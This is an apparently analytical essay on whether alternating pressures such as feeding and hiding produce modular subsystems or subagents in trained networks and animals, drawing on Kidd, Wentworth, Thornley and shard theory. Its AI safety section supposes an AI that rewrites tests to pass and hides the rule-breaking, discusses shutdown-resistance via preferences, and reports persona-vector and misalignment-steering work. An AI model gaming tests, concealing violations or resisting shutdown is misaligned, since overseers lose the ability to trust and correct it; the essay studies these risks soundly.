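After the AI Safety Camp team's attempt to replicate the retina experiment mostly failed, a reader of the team's posts tested alternation directly. The reader trained two sets of networks on pictures of two handwritten digits, x and y, placed side by side. One set always had to output x + y, while the other had to output ax + by, where a and b were random nonzero whole numbers between −8 and 8. These numbers changed every 10 passes through the data and were not given to the network. For the last 10 of the 100 passes, a and b were both 1, so the two sets finished on the same task.

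The most modular solution would recognise each digit separately and combine the answers at the end, so changing the left digit would leave much of the network's activity the same. The reader therefore replaced one digit, measured how much the network's activity changed, and divided that by the activity's overall size. A lower score was meant to indicate a more modular network. The average score was 0.68 with the fixed sum and 0.55 with the changing one, about a fifth lower.

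There were only about four runs of each kind, and once or twice a network trained on changing sums learned nothing. The networks trained on changing sums also spent far less time on x + y itself. Either difference could have affected the scores.

A worse problem is that the score cannot reliably distinguish separate units from mixed ones. Suppose one unit responds only to the left digit and another only to the right. A new left digit changes their activity from (1, 1) to (3, 1), a distance of 2. Two mixed units could instead carry the sum and the difference of these activities, each divided by √2. The same change would then take them from (1.41, 0) to (2.83, 1.41), which is also a distance of 2. The overall size of the activity is the same too, so the completely mixed network scores about 0.95, the same as the completely modular one.

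The reader was also dissatisfied with the score and offered the result only as a sign that changing sums have some effect on a network, which seems right. The test is worth repeating with more runs, and with groups of units disabled to see whether the network can stop recognising one digit and still recognise the other.

### Modules in large models

Small networks may be a poor guide to large ones. The AI Safety Camp team noted that networks with 10 to 100 parameters are usually not modular unless the experimenter makes them so, while larger networks had sometimes seemed modular. One possible reason is that a search cannot manage every interaction among very many parameters, and succeeds only by dividing the network into weakly interacting parts.

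The evidence that large trained networks are modular depends on the measure. Daniel Filian, who had worked on early experiments that found clusters in trained networks, said that a different measure later showed no more modularity than chance. The AI Safety Camp team also found that a measure based on the size of the connections could show significant modularity in a network where a measure based on how strongly units influenced one another showed none.

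Many large language models have modules by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, a component called a router sends each piece of text to a few of the model's many sub-networks, or "experts". Despite the name "expert", the router could divide the text by grammar or punctuation rather than by subject, in which case mathematics and cookery might depend on the same experts. Mittal and colleagues make the related point that when such models perform well, they may do so because the design is easier to train rather than because the experts specialise.

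Developers usually train language models on shuffled text, and the wording often shows what the task is. This resembles the mixed, cued training in which Mittal's team found poor specialisation, although a language model meets far more kinds of task, and specialisation was most valuable with many rules. Later training may come in stages, for example when a model learns to write code after it has learned to hold a conversation. These stages are more like the long blocks in the gate model. Whether they create modules would depend on whether the network can quickly redirect the new task to different parameters or adjusts the ones it already uses.

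### An experiment that could decide the matter

The experiments described so far differ in their tasks, networks and measures of modularity, so they don't isolate the effect of alternation. A better experiment would keep the tasks and data the same and change only the order of training and the presence of a cue.

Each picture could show a piece of fruit on one side and an animal on the other. In a feeding trial, the network has to classify the fruit as ripe or unripe. In a danger trial, it has to classify the animal as a predator or not. It uses the same output for both tasks, and a coloured border indicates which task applies. Every network would receive the same pictures equally often, with the same correct answers. The two kinds of trial would alternate in long blocks for some networks and be mixed for others. For half of each group, the border would be grey and would not indicate the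 task.

| Order | Cue | What it would mean if separate subsystems formed |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Yes | Separable tasks are enough, without any alternation |
| Alternated | Yes | Alternation helps, if the separation is greater than in mixed training |
| Alternated | No | Long blocks can take the place of a cue |
| Mixed | No | Something is wrong with the measure, since no network can tell which question to answer |

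To measure separation, the experimenter would disable groups of units and see which answers became less accurate. If disabling one group cut accuracy on fruit from 95% to 55% and left accuracy on predators at 94%, and disabling another group had the opposite effect, the network would have separate subsystems in the sense that Kidd's argument requires. The experimenter should choose the groups with one set of pictures and test them with another, because in a large network some groups will look specialised by chance. Disabling random groups of the same size would show how much accuracy falls regardless of which units are disabled.

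Disabling units reveals little about a network trained in blocks without a cue, because by the end of a feeding block it responds to every question as if it were about fruit, and its accuracy on predators is already poor. The experimenter could instead start a danger block and time how quickly that accuracy recovers. If it recovers within a few examples, the network has probably kept its old skill, and disabling the units that support that skill beforehand should slow the recovery. If recovery takes as long as the original learning, the feeding block has overwritten the skill.

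A second version should ask both questions about the same half of the picture, for instance whether an animal is good to eat and whether it is dangerous. The two tasks would then need much of the same visual machinery. If alternation still produced separate subsystems, Kidd's argument would hold for more than easily divided problems. Running both versions with simulated evolution as well as gradient descent would show whether the type of local search matters.

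The same comparison would be possible with agents that have to survive. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, evolved populations of more than 60,000 agents that gather food and water, reproduce with mutations, and can kill one another. Foraging and predation both evolved without any explicit reward. The simulation is well suited to studying how the agents' networks are organised, which these behaviours alone do not show. Experimenters can switch the ability to attack on or off, so one population could face constant attacks, another none, and a third attacks that come and go over many generations. Information from all the senses passes through the same 64 values before an agent acts, and disabling the units that produce those values would show whether feeding and avoiding attack depend on different units.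 Bejjani and colleagues found that complex behaviour emerged more reliably on larger maps, where a single run can take about 10 hours on one processor.

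## Whether a separate subsystem amounts to a subagent

A subagent is a subsystem that itself ranks outcomes and selects actions to reach the ones it ranks highest. An experiment could therefore find separate circuits for feeding and hiding without finding subagents. A circuit that detects edges is a module but does not rank outcomes, and a circuit that makes an animal freeze under a looming shadow need not compare freezing with running away. Kidd's heading refers to "specialized subagents", but his argument about food and predators supports only separate subsystems.

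### What would make a subsystem an agent

Elsewhere in *Selection processes for subagents*, Kidd describes "agent modules" as parts that "individually act according to coherent preferences". He says some might pursue long-term goals, while others act coherently without planning ahead. If planning isn't required, almost anything qualifies. The freezing circuit behaves as if it preferred stillness to movement whenever a shadow passes, and it cannot be inconsistent because it has only one response. The definition is more informative when applied to a subsystem that chooses among several actions in several situations.

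In another of Kidd's five processes, an animal must fight or flee before it knows how strong or fast its enemy is. To save time, one part of its brain could work out the best way to fight while another works out the best way to flee, and the animal would use whichever plan suited the enemy. Kidd expects such a subsystem to evolve only if each plan takes a lot of computation that is useless for the other. If the plans are easy to compute, he writes, agent-like circuits may not be necessary.

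The same condition should apply to feeding and hiding. A limpet that clamps to a rock doesn't have to search for a plan, so its defence could be completely separate from its feeding without being an agent. A monkey choosing between a tree, a cliff and the safety of its group has more planning to do.

Kidd also expects that subagents with different goals could share a single "world model", meaning the network's knowledge of how its surroundings work. A feeding subagent and a hiding subagent could use the same eyes and mental map, as long as each evaluated the results for itself. Neither shared machinery, such as the zebrafish tectum, nor separate machinery is enough to settle whether an animal has subagents.

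To test whether an animal has a subagent for hiding, an experimenter could block its usual route to its burrow and see whether it finds another way to reach cover at the first attempt. Success would show that it can pursue the same goal by different means. To test whether the subsystem evaluates outcomes, the experimenter could let the animal discover, while no predator is near, that the burrow has flooded. When a predator appeared, an animal acting from fixed habit would still go to the burrow, but one whose subsystem evaluated outcomes would choose a different refuge.

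The experimenter would then silence the neurons that make food attractive and check whether the animal still hides as flexibly as before. The test must leave the shared map intact, because disabling it would ruin planning for both drives and make two real subagents look like one.

None of the animal experiments described earlier tested hiding in all these ways. The rats' amygdala neurons carried a signal about the robot, but another part of the brain could have used that signal to choose an action. The learners that Dulberg and colleagues built into their agents are closer to being subagents, since each estimated how actions would affect its own need.

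### Committees with a veto

Theorists often describe an agent by a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) argued that an agent can be consistent without one. In his example, an agent with a pepperoni pizza won't swap it for mushroom, and an agent with a mushroom pizza won't swap it for pepperoni. Nobody can exploit this agent through a cycle of trades, because it refuses to trade in either direction. But no utility function over toppings can represent this refusal. If one topping had a higher number, the agent would trade towards it, and if the numbers were equal, it would be willing to swap either way.

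We can describe the agent as a committee of two. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and both must consent to any change. Wentworth argues that such committees can represent any non-circular preferences over a finite number of outcomes, though some preferences require more than two members.

When a forager and a hider share a body, giving each a veto can badly harm the animal. In the earlier example with three places to live, the forager would rank patch A first, patch B second and the refuge last, and the hider would rank them in the opposite order. Every move makes one of them worse off, so the animal stays wherever it starts. Its choices are consistent, but if it starts in the refuge, it stays where it is most likely to die before it is fully grown.

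The committee is also only a description of behaviour. An animal with a single circuit and a strong tendency to stay put would make the same choices. Wentworth does make a bet about mechanism, that a complete map of a human brain would more likely reveal several optimisers negotiating than a single one, but the mathematics doesn't establish it.

Changing preferences also don't show that an animal has two subagents. A single utility function could explain why a hungry mouse crosses open ground for food that a well-fed mouse ignores, without a foraging subagent taking over from a hiding one. The function could rank "a meal while starving" above safety and "a meal while full" below it. An observer who couldn't measure hunger would mistake the change in hunger for a change in preferences.

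### Why the committee might come to act as one agent

Wentworth later changed his view of committees. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that subagents with vetoes can usually do better by making a contract that brings them closer to a single utility function. They credit the idea to Nate Soares, whose *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* grew out of a debate between Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

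Their example also uses pizza, but its numbers work equally well for three places where an animal might feed.

| Place | Forager's score | Hider's score |
|---|---|---|
| Thicket | 1 | 2 |
| Hedge | 2 | 3 |
| Open field | 3 | 1 |

Both subagents prefer the hedge to the thicket. But suppose the animal must cross the field to reach the hedge, and each subagent judges one move at a time. The hider vetoes the move from the thicket to the field, so the animal stays in the thicket. If the animal were already in the field, the forager would veto the move to the hedge.

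Under the contract, the hider stops vetoing the first move and the forager stops vetoing the second. The animal now ranks the hedge first, the field second and the thicket last. Adding the two scores gives the same order, with totals of 5, 4 and 3, so one utility function describes the animal's behaviour.

This contract could be unfair if one kind of move came up more often than the other. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing when the subsystems give way. For example, 100 such animals might include 40 in the thicket that can enter the field and 60 in the field that can enter the hedge. If the hider always gives way and the forager gives way with a probability of two thirds, then on average 40 animals enter the field and 40 leave it. The number in the field stays at 60, while 40 animals have in effect moved from the thicket to the hedge. The foragers' total score rises from 220 to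 260, and the hiders' from 140 to 180.

Circuits in a brain can't make contracts, but Wentworth and Lorell suggest that evolution or gradient descent could set the preferences in advance. For an animal, the pressure towards a single ranking may be stronger than their argument implies. A contract has to benefit both subagents, whereas natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, even if the forager or the hider does worse by its own score. In the example with patches A and B, no move benefits both subagents, so they have nothing to gain from a contract, but selection would still favour animals that moved to patch B.

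A foraging subsystem and a hiding subsystem could come to act as one agent without their circuits merging, because arbitration can combine their scores into a single ranking. *Why Not Subagents?* therefore gives a reason to expect unified behaviour, but does not predict whether a researcher would find one module or two.

Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch. It assumes that the subagents expect the same opportunities, but a forager that smells only food and a hider that sees only predators might expect different ones. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Elliott Thornley objects that the vetoes cause trouble only because the subagents look just one move ahead. He proposes that an agent should reject a sequence of moves if another available sequence is at least as good for every subagent and better for one. An animal following this rule would cross the field to reach the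 hedge, but it could still have no preference between the field and the hedge.

Wentworth replied that agents rarely know in advance which opportunities they will get. For example, an animal that enters the field may find its way to the hedge blocked. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) supports Thornley's side with a formal rule for choosing among whole plans. An agent that follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even if its preferences have gaps. An animal that can plan well may therefore need a complete ranking less than one that reacts to each opportunity as it comes.

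Thornley also shows that filling a gap in an agent's preferences doesn't always help. Suppose an animal can't rank two places and picks the first with probability p. Half the time, picking the first means missing a better version of it later, and half the time the same is true of the second. The chance of missing out is

½p + ½(1 − p) = ½

whatever the value of p. A fixed ranking reduces such losses only if one kind of missed opportunity is more common than the other. For feeding and hiding this is likely, because food and danger usually follow some pattern, but the best ranking will change if the pattern does.

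### Conflict without subagents

An animal might hesitate between food and safety without having a separate subagent for each. In a comment under Kidd's post, a reader suggests that conflict follows from having a limited mind. A whole future is too complicated to think about at once, so a person or animal can attend to only part of it. An animal might be drawn to the edge of a wood when it thinks of the berries there, and put off when it thinks of the fox that hunts there. One evaluator could produce both reactions, and which prevailed would depend on the animal's attention.

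Studying brain damage could help distinguish this explanation from Kidd's. If a single system evaluates every thought, damaging it should disturb the animal's judgement of both berries and foxes. If there are two subagents, some injuries should disturb only one of these judgements. But an injury that stopped the animal from thinking about foxes would also spare its judgement of berries, so the experimenter would have to check that the animal still noticed foxes.

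Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory offers a different explanation, based on learning. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2022) says the theory treats human values as "shards", or context-activated influences on decisions. When a person tells a joke and a friend smiles, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke, and similar thoughts then have more influence when the person is with friends.

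An animal could acquire feeding and hiding shards in the same way. If it often found food by following a smell through tall grass, it would become more likely to follow smells when in tall grass. It might have many such tendencies, each tied to a different setting, instead of a single foraging subsystem with the same goal everywhere. Some might eventually influence plans as well as immediate reactions, making them more like subagents.

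The two accounts also differ over where the separation comes from. In Kidd's account, animals inherit their subsystems, whereas Pope and Turner assume that the brain learns most of its circuits during life. Raising animals without experience of predators would help distinguish these possibilities. If the animals had a hiding circuit that found new routes to cover the first time they met a predator, they could not have acquired it by learning about predators.

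### What separate goals would mean for AI safety

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Kidd is concerned that the systems may instead learn goals that merely accompanied success during training. Hunger is a proxy of this kind. It helped human ancestors survive and reproduce, but people now eat for pleasure even when it harms their health. Kidd suggests that if the brain contains subagents, each may pursue an objective that began as a proxy for passing on genes.

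A hypothetical AI system trained to write software without breaking its developers' rules might acquire one drive to make tests pass and another to avoid being caught breaking rules. Both would improve its score during training. Later, the first might lead it to rewrite the tests, and the second to hide this. A system with one combined goal could also have learned a proxy, so separation isn't the source of this danger, but it does allow the balance between the drives to shift. Kidd doubts that making a brain's subagents more intelligent and better at communicating would reliably lead them to agree on what humans would want after careful reflection.

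Separating goals could also make a system safer. The AI Safety Camp team hoped to learn what selects for modularity so that training could put an agent's goals in separate modules, where developers could find and change them. The benefit would depend on the rest of the system. If a developer removed the hider from the animal with three places to live, nothing would restrain the forager, and it would take the animal to patch A. The module would also have to contain the whole goal, since a copy elsewhere in the network could preserve the behaviour.

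The dispute about committees bears on whether people could switch off an AI system. Thornley proposes giving the system incomplete preferences, so that it has no reason to resist or seek shutdown. Wentworth and Lorell think their argument counts against this plan, because a system under pressure to complete its preferences might lose the incompleteness that kept it safe. Thornley thinks developers could avoid the problem by training for incomplete preferences. But he acknowledges that such a system might not object to having its preferences completed, and that training might complete them anyway.

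### Evidence from trained networks

Turner and colleagues found something like two separable drives in a small network that learned to navigate mazes. During training, its reward was cheese that was always near the top right corner. When they later put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Changing the activity of units that tracked the cheese could make the network ignore it or head for another place. The network developed both tendencies even though its training never alternated between rewarding one goal and rewarding the other.

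In language models, researchers have found separable traits more often than separable goals. In 2025, a team at Anthropic compared a model's internal activity when its instructions called for a trait, such as flattery or malice, with its activity when they called for the opposite. The team called the average difference a "persona vector". Adding this vector to the model's activity strengthened the trait, and subtracting it weakened the trait.

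Researchers at OpenAI reported a related result the same year. They studied models that had begun to misbehave in many ways after further training on narrow sets of bad answers, such as insecure code. One pattern of activity, associated with toxic characters, strongly influenced this misbehaviour. Strengthening the pattern made an ordinary model misbehave, and suppressing it improved the behaviour of a misbehaving model.

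These patterns are useful for finding and changing a model's tendencies, but they don't meet the tests for a subagent. A pattern that makes a model more malicious may alter the choices of a shared planner without ranking outcomes itself. It can also be spread across many units that do other work, so it need not be a module.

Neither team tested whether alternating pressures had produced the patterns. Anthropic's researchers found their patterns by changing the instructions given to a trained model, and OpenAI's researchers studied the effects of further training on bad answers. Language models learn from text that contains many kinds of character, so a model could learn to represent different personas even if its training objective never changed.
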